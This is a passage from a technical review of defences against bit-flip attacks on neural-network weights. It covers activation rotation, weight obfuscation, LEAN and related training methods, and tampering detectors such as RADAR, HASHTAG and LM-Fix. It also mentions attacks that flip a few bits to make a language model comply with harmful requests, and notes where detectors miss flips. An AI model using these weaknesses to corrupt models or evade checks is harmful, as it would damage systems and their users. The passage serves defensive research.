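In language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. In OPT-125M, a small language model, the catastrophic single flips were in weights that all multiplied the same input channel. That channel's activations reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same flip did about 30 times as much damage there as in an ordinary channel.

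The defence mixes the large activations with the others. It multiplies the activations $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects them without changing their overall length, and applies the reverse operation to the weights $W$. Because $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, the two operations cancel:

$$(XQ)(Q^{\top}W) = XW .$$

A layer with two inputs shows the effect. Suppose the activations are (10, 0) and the weights are 0.3 and 0.5, so the output is 3. The matrix

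$$Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix}$$

turns the activations into about (7.07, 7.07) and the weights into about 0.566 and −0.141. The output is still 3. If a bit flip now moves one weight by 0.256, the output changes by 1.81, compared with 2.56 for the first weight before the rotation.

A flip in the second weight used to be harmless because that weight multiplied zero, but now it also changes the output by 1.81. Rotation reduces the worst damage a single flip can do, but increases the damage from flips elsewhere. This is a good trade-off against an attacker who can make only a few flips, and it improves with more inputs. Spreading one large activation evenly over 4,096 channels makes it 64 times smaller in each.

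Full mixing takes time, so the defence uses a sensitivity map to mix the most sensitive channels with the largest number of others. To make the map, it records the largest activation in each channel on sample text. Each round of mixing doubles the number of channels that share an activation and divides the activation's size in each channel by $\sqrt2$. The owner transforms the weights only once, but the activations need mixing every time the model runs. The transformed weights must also be quantized again, which introduces small rounding differences.

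### Tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B

The researchers tested the defence on eight language models, including two with about seven billion weights. In the random tests, each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, which gave about 15.6 million flips per trial. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity rose above 100. For the chosen flips, they ran a new progressive bit search on the rotated weights, so the attacker had an up-to-date map.

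| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the undamaged, undefended model | 6.13 | 5.18 |
| Failures in 1,000 random trials, undefended | 34 | 1 |
| Failures in 1,000 random trials, rotated | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity after 100 chosen flips, rotated | 6.84 | 5.31 |
| Bits needed to recreate a known one-bit failure | 6,133 | 12,197 |
| Extra storage | 0.10% | not measured |
| Extra time to read a prompt | 6.1% | not measured |
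| Extra time to generate each token | 4.8% | not measured |

The random trials are convincing evidence for Qwen2.5-7B but weak evidence for Llama-2-7B, which failed only once without protection. The chosen flips are stronger evidence. Every undefended model exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 18 flips, while both rotated models stayed close to normal after 100 flips. Qwen2.5-7B also kept its accuracy close to normal, with 71.5% on questions from four MMLU subjects and 72% and 84% on two tests of everyday reasoning. Those two tests had only 100 questions each, too few to detect small changes.

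Reproducing one particular failure in the rotated model takes the thousands of bit flips listed in the table. The paper warns that this is not the minimum needed to break the model, because a different set of flips might do as much damage with fewer bits. The search for chosen flips tests this more directly, but it stopped at 100 flips.

The sensitivity map mainly made the defence faster. QuaRot-Had, a rotation designed by other researchers to improve quantization, mixes channels without ranking them. It protected both seven-billion-weight models about as well as the map-based rotation did, but on Qwen2.5-7B it added 22.7% to the time needed to read a prompt. The map still matters when mixing is partial. When the researchers mixed the same amount but assigned channels at random, 100 chosen flips raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity to 181,000. On two of the smallest models, the map-based rotation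 withstood at least about twice as many flips as QuaRot-Had.

FaR (2024), an earlier defence, spreads work more literally, by rewiring a network so that other connections share the role of vulnerable ones. In the same tests, perplexity rose above 100 within 46 bit flips for every model with FaR. FaR also made Qwen2.5-7B take more than five times as long to read a prompt, though it was designed for much smaller models and the version tested may not be the fastest possible.

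In all of these tests, the attacker could change only the INT8 weights of the main layers, not the scales, the embeddings or the weights of the normalization steps (which keep activations at a steady size). A changed scale affects a whole group of weights at once, and rotation can't protect the normalization weights because it would change what those steps compute. The attacker also couldn't alter the stored instructions for the rotation. For Qwen2.5-7B these take up only about 6.5 megabytes, so keeping three copies would take little extra memory.

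### Moving weights out of an attacker's reach

The ObfusBFA defence by Yan and colleagues moves the sensitive weights without changing their values. An attacker who has studied a public model knows how far each weight is from the start of the file. ObfusBFA ranks the weights by gradient, then inserts a random number of dummy neurons or layers before the sensitive ones. This shifts every later weight in memory, so a bit flip at the old position hits a different weight, most likely a harmless one. The system then ranks the weights again and redraws the random numbers if any sensitive weight has landed on an address that held a sensitive weight before.

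The dummy neurons have weights of zero, so they add nothing to the output. A dummy layer passes its input through unchanged and then applies the activation function, the step that follows each layer's multiplication, a second time. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the repeat changes nothing because no negative numbers are left. The smoother functions in many language models would give different results if applied twice. The experiments used only image classifiers.

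Ten chosen bit flips cut an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.8% to 0.1%. With ObfusBFA, the same attack had no measurable effect. On five networks, ObfusBFA also reduced the success rate of attacks aimed at particular misclassifications from 77–100% to 0–21%. It made a ResNet-20 run 6.6% slower. Yan and colleagues protect the program code in a similar way, by inserting instructions that do nothing. This restored normal accuracy against flips in the critical jumps described earlier.

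ObfusBFA works only if the attacker cannot learn the random numbers or see the altered model, though the attacker may know the original weights and how the defense works. Most of this research assumes a much stronger, white-box attacker, who could rank the altered model's weights and attack the highest-ranked ones.

Yan and colleagues suggest drawing new random numbers about every ten minutes, in case an attacker works out the layout. They justify the interval by saying that Rowhammer attacks can take hours, but elsewhere they say that flipping the bits may take only dozens of seconds. If so, an attacker who learned the layout early in an interval would have time to use it.

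They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and flips a wider range of bits, up to 11 addresses on either side of each target. Most networks stayed within a few points of their normal accuracy, though ResNet-32 lost 8 to 9 points. This is a weak test because the search range is so narrow. In most layers of a ResNet-20, one dummy neuron adds at least 144 weights, so the real targets had usually moved much further than 11 addresses.

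Moving weights also does little against an attack like *GPUHammer*, which did not need to pick out sensitive weights. Inserting whole dummy weights changes which weight has a bit in a vulnerable memory cell, but that bit's position within the weight stays the same, so a flip that would have hit one weight's top exponent bit hits another's instead.

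## Can training leave fewer weights that need protection?

Most of the defences described so far leave the trained network as it is, and they add more overhead when more of its weights are sensitive. Training can reduce the number of sensitive weights. Rahaman and Bhunia score a weight by multiplying its gradient by the distance a sign-bit flip would move it, so reducing either factor should leave fewer weights with high scores. Their training method, LEAN, aims to reduce both.

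### Shortening the flip

In INT8 storage, the largest weight in a layer sets the flip distance for the whole layer. In the earlier example, one outlying weight of 1.27 made every flip in its layer five times as long. If training reduces that weight to 0.254, the size of the next largest, every score in the layer falls to a fifth, even though only one weight has changed.

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) applied this idea before LEAN by keeping weights within fixed limits throughout training. The network had to lower its loss without using large weights, and it ended up with weights of much more uniform size. Random bit errors then changed its outputs far less. Shrinking all the weights together might not be expected to help in this way, since a flip would be just as large relative to them.

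Chitsaz, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Training DNNs Resilient to Adversarial and Random Bit-Flips by Learning Quantization Ranges*, replaced the fixed limits with a range that each layer learns. Their method, WCAT, shrinks the ranges as far as it can without losing much accuracy. Chitsaz Zade Allaf (2023), in *Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs*, explains that a narrower range makes rounding finer but stops the network from representing the large weights it may need.

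### Lowering the gradients

Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, penalized large gradients to make networks tolerate rounding. If rounding moves each weight by at most $\delta$, then by the straight-line estimate the loss rises by at most

$$\delta \sum_i \lvert g_i\rvert ,$$

so training the network to keep this sum small should make rounding less harmful.

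The argument is weaker for bit flips because they move weights much further. In the example layer without the outlier, a sign-bit flip moves a weight 256 times as far as the largest rounding error does. For a weight with a gradient of 0.002 and a curvature of 0.05, the gradient accounts for 99% of the estimated damage from rounding but only 24% of the damage from the flip. Curvature accounts for the rest. Halving the flip distance would halve the gradient's part of the damage and quarter the curvature's part.

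### LEAN's objective

LEAN adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_\lambda = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(P_{\text{tail}} + \beta\,P_{\text{clip}}).$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The first penalty is the average score of the most sensitive weights:

$$P_{\text{tail}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in T} d_i ,$$

where $d_i$ is the score of weight $i$, $T$ is the set of the 1% of weights with the highest scores, and $k$ is the number of weights in that set. LEAN treats the flip distances as fixed when it computes the effect of this penalty, so the penalty can lower scores only by lowering gradients.

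The second penalty acts on the flip distances:

$$P_{\text{clip}} = \sum_\ell \text{mean}\big(\text{relu}(\lvert W_\ell\rvert - q_{99}(\lvert W_\ell\rvert))\big)^2 .$$

$W_\ell$ stands for the weights of layer $\ell$, and $q_{99}$ is the size that 99% of them stay below. The relu function replaces negative numbers with zero, so only the largest 1% of weights in each layer contribute, and each contributes more the further it exceeds $q_{99}$.

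The owner chooses $\lambda$, which sets the strength of both penalties. The range penalty's relative strength, $\beta$, is 100 in every experiment.

Lowering a gradient requires computing how the gradient changes, which takes a second backward pass. LEAN runs this pass on every fourth training step and multiplies the result by four. The standard recipe gives a trained network ten more passes through the training data and takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. On one A6000 card, the recipe took about nine minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and one to three hours for the ImageNet networks.

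### Nine image classifiers

To measure the effect, Rahaman and Bhunia took the score that separated the top 1% of weights from the rest in each original network, then counted how many weights still exceeded it after training.

| Network and data | Sensitive weights before | Sensitive weights after | Reduction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 112,000 | 13,000 | 9 times | 95.1% | 94.9% |
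| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 235,000 | 18,000 | 13 times | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 147,000 | 16,000 | 9 times | 92.9% | 92.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 112,000 | 11,000 | 10 times | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 237,000 | 31,000 | 8 times | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 148,000 | 13,000 | 11 times | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 117,000 | 19,000 | 6 times | 69.9% | 69.9% |
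| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 255,000 | 51,000 | 5 times | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1,383,000 | 199,000 | 7 times | 73.4% | 73.3% |

The estimated damage also became less concentrated. The top 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of it in the first network, and the new top 1% accounted for 10.8% after training.

Most of these results come from single runs, so the small differences in accuracy mean little. The reduction in weights above the threshold looks stable, since three runs on the first network all left about 0.11% of them. On ImageNet, the accuracy comparison may favor LEAN because Rahaman and Bhunia fine-tuned those networks on 40,000 images from the validation set and tested them on the other 10,000, while the original networks had no extra training.

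### Three language models

LEAN helped language models less. Rahaman and Bhunia fine-tuned three small ones on a million tokens (words or parts of words) and compared them with copies fine-tuned the same way but without the penalties.

| Model | $\lambda$ | Weights above the 1% threshold | Reduction | Perplexity without LEAN | Perplexity with LEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 10 | 0.58% | 1.7 times | 13.86 | 14.51 |
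| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 0.43% | 2.3 times | 11.47 | 12.09 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 0.19% | 5.3 times | 11.47 | 13.96 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 3 | 0.29% | 3.4 times | 10.78 | 12.90 |

The paper's introduction reports a 1.7- to 5.3-fold reduction, and a later passage reports 1.7- to 3.4-fold for settings suitable for real use. Even the narrower range is generous, because its upper end comes from Qwen2-1.5B, whose perplexity rose by 2.1, and the paper describes that penalty as too strong. In the two runs where perplexity rose by less than one point, the reductions were 1.7-fold and 2.3-fold.

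### The range penalty does most of the work

The real-flip test described earlier included versions of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with each penalty separately. Its full results also cover versions trained with both penalties together and, for comparison, with a general penalty on the size of all gradients.

| Training | Accuracy | Average flip distance, relative to ordinary | Weights above threshold | Loss increase per flip, worst 100 |
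|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 1.00 | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| General gradient penalty | 94.5% | 1.02 | 0.64% | 0.026 |
| LEAN's gradient penalty only | 94.5% | 0.99 | 0.87% | 0.030 |
| LEAN's range penalty only | 95.1% | 0.51 | 0.13% | 0.012 |
| Both LEAN penalties | 94.9% | 0.51 | 0.11% | 0.009 |

The range penalty alone achieved 0.019 of the total 0.022 reduction in damage, without reducing accuracy. It roughly halved the average flip distance and cut the damage by a factor of 2.6. That is about what one would expect if the damage came partly from gradients and partly from curvature, since halving the distance halves the effect of gradients and cuts the effect of curvature to a quarter.

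The gradient penalty reduced the remaining damage by another 25%, but had almost no effect when used alone. Making the penalty ten times stronger produced the misleading map described earlier, in which the scores fell but the real damage did not.

Training with LEAN cut the number of weights above the sensitivity threshold to about a ninth, but the 100 most harmful flips still did nearly 30% as much damage as before. An owner therefore has fewer weights to protect after this training, but still needs to protect those that remain above the threshold.

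### Why the sensitive set cannot shrink to zero

The range penalty can bring a layer's largest weights down to the size of its ordinary ones. Shrinking the range further would mean clipping ordinary weights too. The flip distance $\Delta_\ell$ can therefore fall by at most the layer's outlier ratio:

$$\frac{\Delta_\ell^{\text{before}}}{\Delta_\ell^{\text{after}}} \le \frac{\max\lvert W_\ell\rvert}{q_{99}(\lvert W_\ell\rvert)} .$$

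This ratio is 5 in the example layer with the outlier, but only 1.7 in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. There is therefore little to gain in the ResNet layer, and lowering its large gradients would change what the network computes. That layer kept 92% of its sensitive weights.

The deep layers had no sensitive weights left. Four-fifths of the 12,600 remaining sensitive weights were in the first layer and the group of layers just after it, which together hold about 1.3% of the network's weights.

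A stronger penalty did not help much. In this network, the sensitive share levelled off near 0.1% once $\lambda$ reached 30, while accuracy began to fall. At $\lambda = 100$, the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost one percentage point of accuracy. Applying the penalties during the last ten passes of the original training led to a similar minimum share, between 0.04% and 0.14% on six networks, as long as the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed as high as in fine-tuning. This usually lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.7 points, but by 1.3 points on one network.

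### Savings in check bits

When fewer weights are sensitive, an error-correcting code needs to cover less of the model. Rahaman and Bhunia required the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to have 95% accuracy when 6% of the bits in the covered weights are wrong, and to lose no accuracy after 25 bit flips chosen by progressive bit search. They used the code that repairs 12 errors per codeword.

| Training | Weights covered | Check bits, as a share of weight bits | Accuracy lost after 25 flips |
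|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.5% | 11.5% | 0.52 points |
| Ordinary | 19.2% | 17.6% | 0.48 points |
| Ordinary | 20.0% | 18.0% | none |
| LEAN, $\lambda = 10$ | 5.3% | 4.8% | none |
| LEAN, $\lambda = 40$ | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.16 points |

The ordinary network needed 18.0% and the LEAN network 4.8%, which the paper reports as a saving of 3.7 times. The size of the saving depends heavily on the requirement of no loss. An owner willing to lose about half a point could protect the ordinary network with 11.5%. The LEAN network might then need less too, but the paper did not test lower coverage. The network trained with the stronger penalty narrowly failed the no-loss requirement, so small differences between single runs determine which networks pass.

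The saving means that fewer insensitive weights have to change to store the code's check bits. It does not make an INT8 model smaller, because the check bits are hidden in the low bits of existing weights. The LEAN network also seemed more tolerant of errors in weights the code did not cover. When 6% of the bits in those weights were wrong, its accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 88.0% for the ordinary network with 20% coverage. That result depends partly on which layers the random errors hit.

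### Giving sensitive weights more bits

A sensitivity map can also help compress a model. In LEAN's storage format, the most sensitive weights keep 8 bits, the next group gets 6, and the rest get 4 or 3. When fewer weights are highly sensitive, more of the bit budget is left for the others. Rahaman and Bhunia compared this format with LSQ on the ImageNet ResNet-50. LSQ is an established method that learns the rounding step during training and gives every weight the same number of bits.

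| Format | Bits per weight, without the map | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 8.00 | 80.7% |
| LSQ | 4.00 | 78.4% |
| Bits assigned by sensitivity | 4.00 | 78.9% |
| Bits assigned by sensitivity, with LEAN | 4.00 | 79.6% |
| LSQ | 3.00 | 74.4% |
| Bits assigned by sensitivity | 3.29 | 76.8% |
| Bits assigned by sensitivity, with LEAN | 3.29 | 77.2% |

At 3.29 bits, most of the gain over LSQ comes from assigning bits by sensitivity, and LEAN's penalties add only 0.4 points. The weights take up 10.5 megabytes instead of 25.6, the 2.4-fold reduction that the paper headlines.

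That figure leaves out the record of each weight's width, which the computer needs to find where one weight ends and the next begins. Recording which of four possible widths each weight has takes 2 bits per weight, or about 1 bit with compression, according to the paper.

With the compressed record included, the 3.29-bit format takes about 4.3 bits per weight, or 13.7 megabytes. With the uncompressed record, it takes 5.3 bits, or 16.9 megabytes. Plain 4-bit LSQ is both smaller, at 12.8 megabytes, and more accurate, at 78.4% against 77.2%. Assigning one width to a whole block of weights would make the record much smaller, but the paper did not measure the accuracy of that version. The paper's estimate of 59% less energy for fetching weights also leaves out the record.

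The compressed model is also harder to protect. At 3 bits, a sign-bit flip can change almost any weight by its full size, so nearly the whole model becomes sensitive. Rahaman and Bhunia had to add a second code for the sign bits and make other changes. These changes lowered the ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy to about 72% before any attack.

### Penalizing curvature

Since curvature causes much of the damage from large flips, training could penalize it directly. Pranto, Kim and colleagues did this for image classifiers with 32-bit weights in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025). Computing the curvature in every direction would take too long, so they estimated it from random directions during training.

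After the training, 33.6% of the weights in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than a tenth, down from 40.1%. The progressive bit search attack needed 31 flips instead of 13 in one ImageNet network, and 29 instead of 11 in another. With the training, NeuroPots, a defence that plants decoy neurons for attackers to hit, gave the same resistance with 60 to 80% fewer decoys.

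A third of the weights in that ResNet-18 remained dangerous. This is unsurprising in floating-point storage, because a flat loss around a weight's normal value offers little help against a flip of the top exponent bit, which can move the weight far outside the flat region.

The curvature penalty made training on CIFAR-10 take about ten times as much computation. Pranto and colleagues reduced this to 1.18 times for the ImageNet ResNet-50 by applying the penalty only to the last few layers. LEAN's results suggest that this restriction has a drawback for INT8 networks, because the sensitive weights that are hardest to remove are in the early layers.

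### Older defences in the same test

Training can also restrict the values that weights can take. He, Rakin and colleagues (2020), in *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, trained networks whose weights have only two possible values, so a flip can only swap one for the other. They also tried a looser version, piecewise clustering, which pulls the weights towards two values without requiring them to match exactly. They reported that attackers needed 19 times as many flips against one network and 480 times as many against another.

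FaR, the rewiring defence described earlier, needs no retraining. Nazari, Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Forget and Rewire* that attackers needed 1.6 to 4 times as many bit flips against it, and that it added up to 4.5% to running time and 9.3% to storage.

Rahaman and Bhunia ran progressive bit search against these methods on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, without any error-correcting code.

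| Training | Weights above threshold | Accuracy after 10 flips | Accuracy after 25 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00% | 41% | 11% |
| Piecewise clustering | 0.89% | 44% | 11% |
| Curvature penalty | 1.01% | 44% | 11% |
| FaR | 1.05% | 16% | 10% |
| WCAT | 0.17% | 80% | 48% |
| LEAN, $\lambda = 40$ | 0.11% | 81% | 36% |

The two methods that limit the range did far better than the others, which fits the results of training with each penalty separately. WCAT did better than LEAN after 25 flips, but LEAN did better when a code protected 1% of the weights. Without a code, every network's accuracy fell to chance or close to it within 100 flips.

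The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Rahaman and Bhunia trained them on the same ten-pass schedule as LEAN instead of using their original training recipes. FaR was also designed for the linear layers of transformers, the networks behind most language models, but ResNet-18 consists almost entirely of convolutional layers.

### Training with simulated errors

FlipGuard, as described earlier, fine-tunes a language model on randomly corrupted copies of its weights. At each step, Chen and colleagues run the clean and damaged versions on the same text and penalize the difference between their outputs:

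$$L = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{SC}}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big\lVert f_{\tilde\theta}(x) - f_{\theta}(x)\big\rVert .$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\theta$ the clean weights, $\tilde\theta$ the damaged weights, $f(x)$ the model's output for the text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ the average over the training texts. The constant $\lambda_{\text{SC}}$ sets how much the difference counts. If $\lambda_{\text{SC}}$ is too large, the model adapts to the errors but does worse at its task. With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, the method took 22% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning.

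Without the exponent mask, this fine-tuning raised GPT-2's accuracy on film reviews by 1.7 points at a 1% error rate and by 10.2 points at a 10% rate. At 10%, the mask alone added 10.8 points and the two together added 13.3, so they seem to fix many of the same errors.

The doubts about how Chen and colleagues simulated errors apply here too. They report that Llama-3.2-1B, with no defence, still scored 67.8 on a reading test, down from 86.2, at a 1% error rate, which means about ten million flips in a model with a billion weights. *RangeGuard* (2026), which proposes a memory code that records the range each value should lie in, found that one flip in a critical position was enough to reduce the same model's accuracy significantly. If the simulated errors were milder than real ones, the fine-tuned models may have learned to tolerate only those milder errors.

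Chen and colleagues measured how well a model tolerates random errors on average. They did not count sensitive weights before and after the fine-tuning. A model could become more tolerant on average and still have the few bits that can ruin it if flipped.

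## Can watching selected weights reveal tampering?

Training can reduce the number of sensitive weights, but some always remain. An owner who lacks the storage to repair every weight can still watch for changes, which takes fewer bits.

Detection also tolerates gaps in coverage better than repair does. In the earlier test of *SANAI*, 500 chosen flips ruined an ImageNet ResNet-18 because some hit weights outside the protected tenth. But at least 380 hit protected weights, and a detector monitoring those weights would have needed only one hit to raise an alarm.

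After an alarm, the owner can stop the model, load a clean copy, repair the damaged part or switch to a backup system. Reloading restores the weights but leaves the memory as vulnerable as before, so the attacker may be able to flip the same bits again. Repeated reloads also take the model out of service, which may be the attacker's goal.

### How to judge a detector

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Some papers report the share of flips detected, which gives a lower figure for the same detector. For example, if each flip has an independent 50% chance of being detected, an attack with ten flips goes undetected only about once in 1,000 times.

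The false-alarm rate is the share of checks on an unaltered model that raise an alarm. Even a low rate matters because most checks take place when nobody is attacking. At a rate of 3%, 1,000 checks a day on an unaltered model would raise about 30 false alarms.

The third measure is the delay between the flip and the alarm. Any answer the model gives in that time may be wrong.

### Signatures over groups of weights

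A signature is a small checksum over a group of weights. The computer keeps it in memory the attacker cannot reach. Unchanged weights always give the same signature, so comparing signatures causes no false alarms as long as the stored ones stay intact.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, use a two-bit signature for each group. If $M$ is the sum of the group's INT8 weights, the two bits are

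$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2 .$$

Suppose the sum is 300, which gives the signature 10. If a weight of 37 has its sign bit flipped, it becomes −91 and the sum falls to 172, which gives 01. A single sign-bit flip always moves the sum by 128, so it changes $S_B$. Two flips in the same direction move the sum by 256 and change $S_A$ instead. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

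RADAR covers every weight but focuses on the top bit, the sign bit, because progressive bit search usually flips that one. In 100 attacks of ten flips each per network, all 1,000 flips in a small ResNet-20 and 913 of 1,000 in an ImageNet ResNet-18 hit sign bits. RADAR detected about 96% of the flips in the ResNet-18. With groups of 512 weights, its signatures took up 5.6 kilobytes and slowed the network by 1.8% in simulation. A standard cyclic redundancy check, which detects many kinds of errors, needed 36.4 kilobytes and slowed the network by 9.7%.

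Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, do select what to watch by sensitivity. They score each weight by the square of its gradient times its value, and each layer by the average of its five highest scores. The detector then watches only the highest-scoring layers, with one 8-bit hash for each. It reads a layer's weights one at a time and updates the hash with a shuffled table $T$ of the numbers from 0 to 255:

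$$h_i = T(h_{i-1} \oplus x_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the next weight and $\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ. The table never gives the same output for two different inputs, so a change to one weight always changes the final hash. If several weights in the layer change, the hash has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same.

The test used 50 runs of progressive bit search on each of six 8-bit networks.

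| Network and data | Average flips per attack | Layers in the network | Layers watched | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90 | 11 | 1 | 100% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 100% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 25 | 8 | 1 | 100% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 8 | 21 | 2 | 100% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 9 | 37 | 3 | 100% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 3 | 53 | 3 | 96.2% |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 3 | 53 | 5 | 100% |

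The detector raised no false alarms, used at most 1.3 kilobytes and added less than 1% to the running time. MobileNet-V2 was the hardest to watch because three flips were enough to ruin it, which gave the detector few chances to catch one. The detector had to watch seven layers in ResNet-18 and eight in ResNet-20 to catch every flip instead of at least one per attack.

An earlier system, WED (2020), also chose sensitive weights to watch, but it compared approximate codes. In Javaheripi and Koushanfar's comparison, it detected 96% to 100% of attacks, with false-alarm rates of 4% to 12%.

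### Decoy neurons

NeuroPots (2023) was designed to draw attackers towards the watched weights. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes the defence as increasing the activations of a few chosen "honey" neurons. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so tripling a neuron's activation triples the gradients of the weights that multiply it, other things being equal. Those weights then rise in the attacker's ranking. The owner monitors them and replaces them with clean copies if they change. This restored accuracy to about 90%.

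The decoys depend on the attacker using gradients to choose weights. An attacker who ranks weights by magnitude has no particular reason to pick the decoys. The two newer detectors described next check the model's behaviour instead of using decoys.

### Checking the model's behaviour

A flipped weight usually changes the numbers that pass through the network, so a detector can check those instead of the weights. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed test text through a language model, compares the last layer's output with a stored result, and raises an alarm if they differ. It does not use a sensitivity map, because a change in almost any weight can affect that output.

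Some changes still go undetected, because the weight may multiply a zero or rounding may remove the difference before it reaches the last layer. A longer test text gives each weight more chances to affect the output, but takes longer to run. The researchers injected 500,000 random single flips into each of ten models. The table gives the share of flips detected and the extra running time when the test runs after every response of up to 200 tokens.

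| Model and format | Test of 10 tokens | Test of 200 tokens | Test of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, 32-bit | 84.4%, 0.8% slower | 96.6%, 7.7% slower | 98.9%, 28.9% slower |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit floating point | 68.4%, 0.5% slower | 97.1%, 2.2% slower | 99.2%, 8.9% slower |
| Phi-4 mini, INT8 | 96.7%, 0.6% slower | 99.8%, 1.4% slower | 99.9%, 4.5% slower |
| Qwen2 7B, 16-bit | 65.8%, 0.8% slower | 91.4%, 3.4% slower | 96.8%, 12.5% slower |
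| Llama 2 13B, 16-bit | 67.0%, 0.6% slower | 91.1%, 1.0% slower | 97.7%, 3.5% slower |

At 200 tokens, five of the ten models fall short of the detection rate of more than 94% claimed in the abstract. Attacks with several flips are easier to catch. If a detector misses 2.9% of single flips and the misses are independent, it will miss both flips in a two-flip attack less than once in 1,000 attacks. LM-Fix detected every tested version of two published attacks that use 5 to 25 flips to make a model comply with harmful requests, though only on the 3B model.

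Tahmasivand and colleagues call the undetected flips "silent safe" because the flips mostly hit the lowest bits and did not noticeably change perplexity. Their position in the low bits is a good reason to think they are harmless, but the stable perplexity is weaker evidence, since the SilentStriker attack did serious damage while barely raising perplexity.

The paper does not give a false-alarm rate. An exact comparison should raise no false alarms if the test always produces the same output, but floating-point results can differ slightly when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order, so an owner would have to keep the calculation identical every time.

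*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes counters inside an AI chip that summarize each layer's activations during normal use, such as the share close to zero and how often extreme values occur, so it needs no special test text. A small classifier, trained on clean and attacked models, then classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. The designers select the most informative counters rather than particular weights to watch.

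Activations also vary from one input to the next, so BARE-AI has to separate the effect of a bit flip from ordinary variation. In 32-bit models, its performance depended heavily on which bit flipped.

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Averaged over all 32 bits, these figures imply about 79% accuracy for a single random flip. In a separate test of single random flips, accuracy was 91.3%, with 4.2% false alarms, so the two tests may have used different ways of choosing bits. Against progressive bit search, the detector reached 95% or 96% accuracy on three image classifiers. Its accuracy on language models ranged from 74% to 95%, even though those attacks generally used 100 or more flips.

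The full set of counters made image classifiers about 10% slower and added less than 4% to the chip's area and less than 3% to its energy use. With 20 counters, the slowdown was 6.3% and detection accuracy was 93.6%. However, the detection results come from a large classifier running in software, while the hardware overheads come from a much smaller one designed for the chip. Rahaman and colleagues do not report how much accuracy the smaller version keeps.

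### A checker between memory and processor

*SANAI* uses sensitivity to select weights for repair, but its proposed hardware checker examines every weight. The checker sits between the weight memory and the processor and tests each block of 16 weights as the processor fetches it. It therefore raises an alarm when the model first uses a damaged block, and it needs no extra memory reads.

Each block contains a small error-correcting code. The top seven bits of the 16 weights make up 112 data bits, and the lowest bits of 14 of the weights hold the check bits. Flipping any one to four of these 126 bits raises an alarm. The lowest bits of the other two weights are outside the code, but flipping one of them changes the weight by only one step.

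The researchers injected 70,192 single flips, covering all eight bit positions, and the checker detected every one. It raised no false alarms on 100 images and caused no delays. It added 0.41% to the chip's logic area and 0.63% to its power use. The test network had only about 140,000 weights, and the checker is meant for scattered flips rather than bursts. The overhead per block should stay the same in a larger model, but the researchers calculated the energy use of larger models instead of measuring it.

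A second version caught every flip of the second-highest bit but missed every flip of the sign bit, the bit that matters most. It adds and subtracts the weights of a block and records whether the total falls in an odd or even interval of width 64. A sign-bit flip moves the total by 128, or two intervals, so the record doesn't change.

The checker raises alarms but makes no repairs, because a hardware repair could damage the weights further. Its code can repair two errors per block. When a block had three errors, a version that made repairs silently wrote wrong weights 47% of the time. *SANAI* therefore leaves repair to the stronger code in software.

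### Finding and undoing the damage

Loading a clean copy is the safest response, but it can be slow for a large model, especially on a device that has to download it. Several systems are designed to repair the running model instead.

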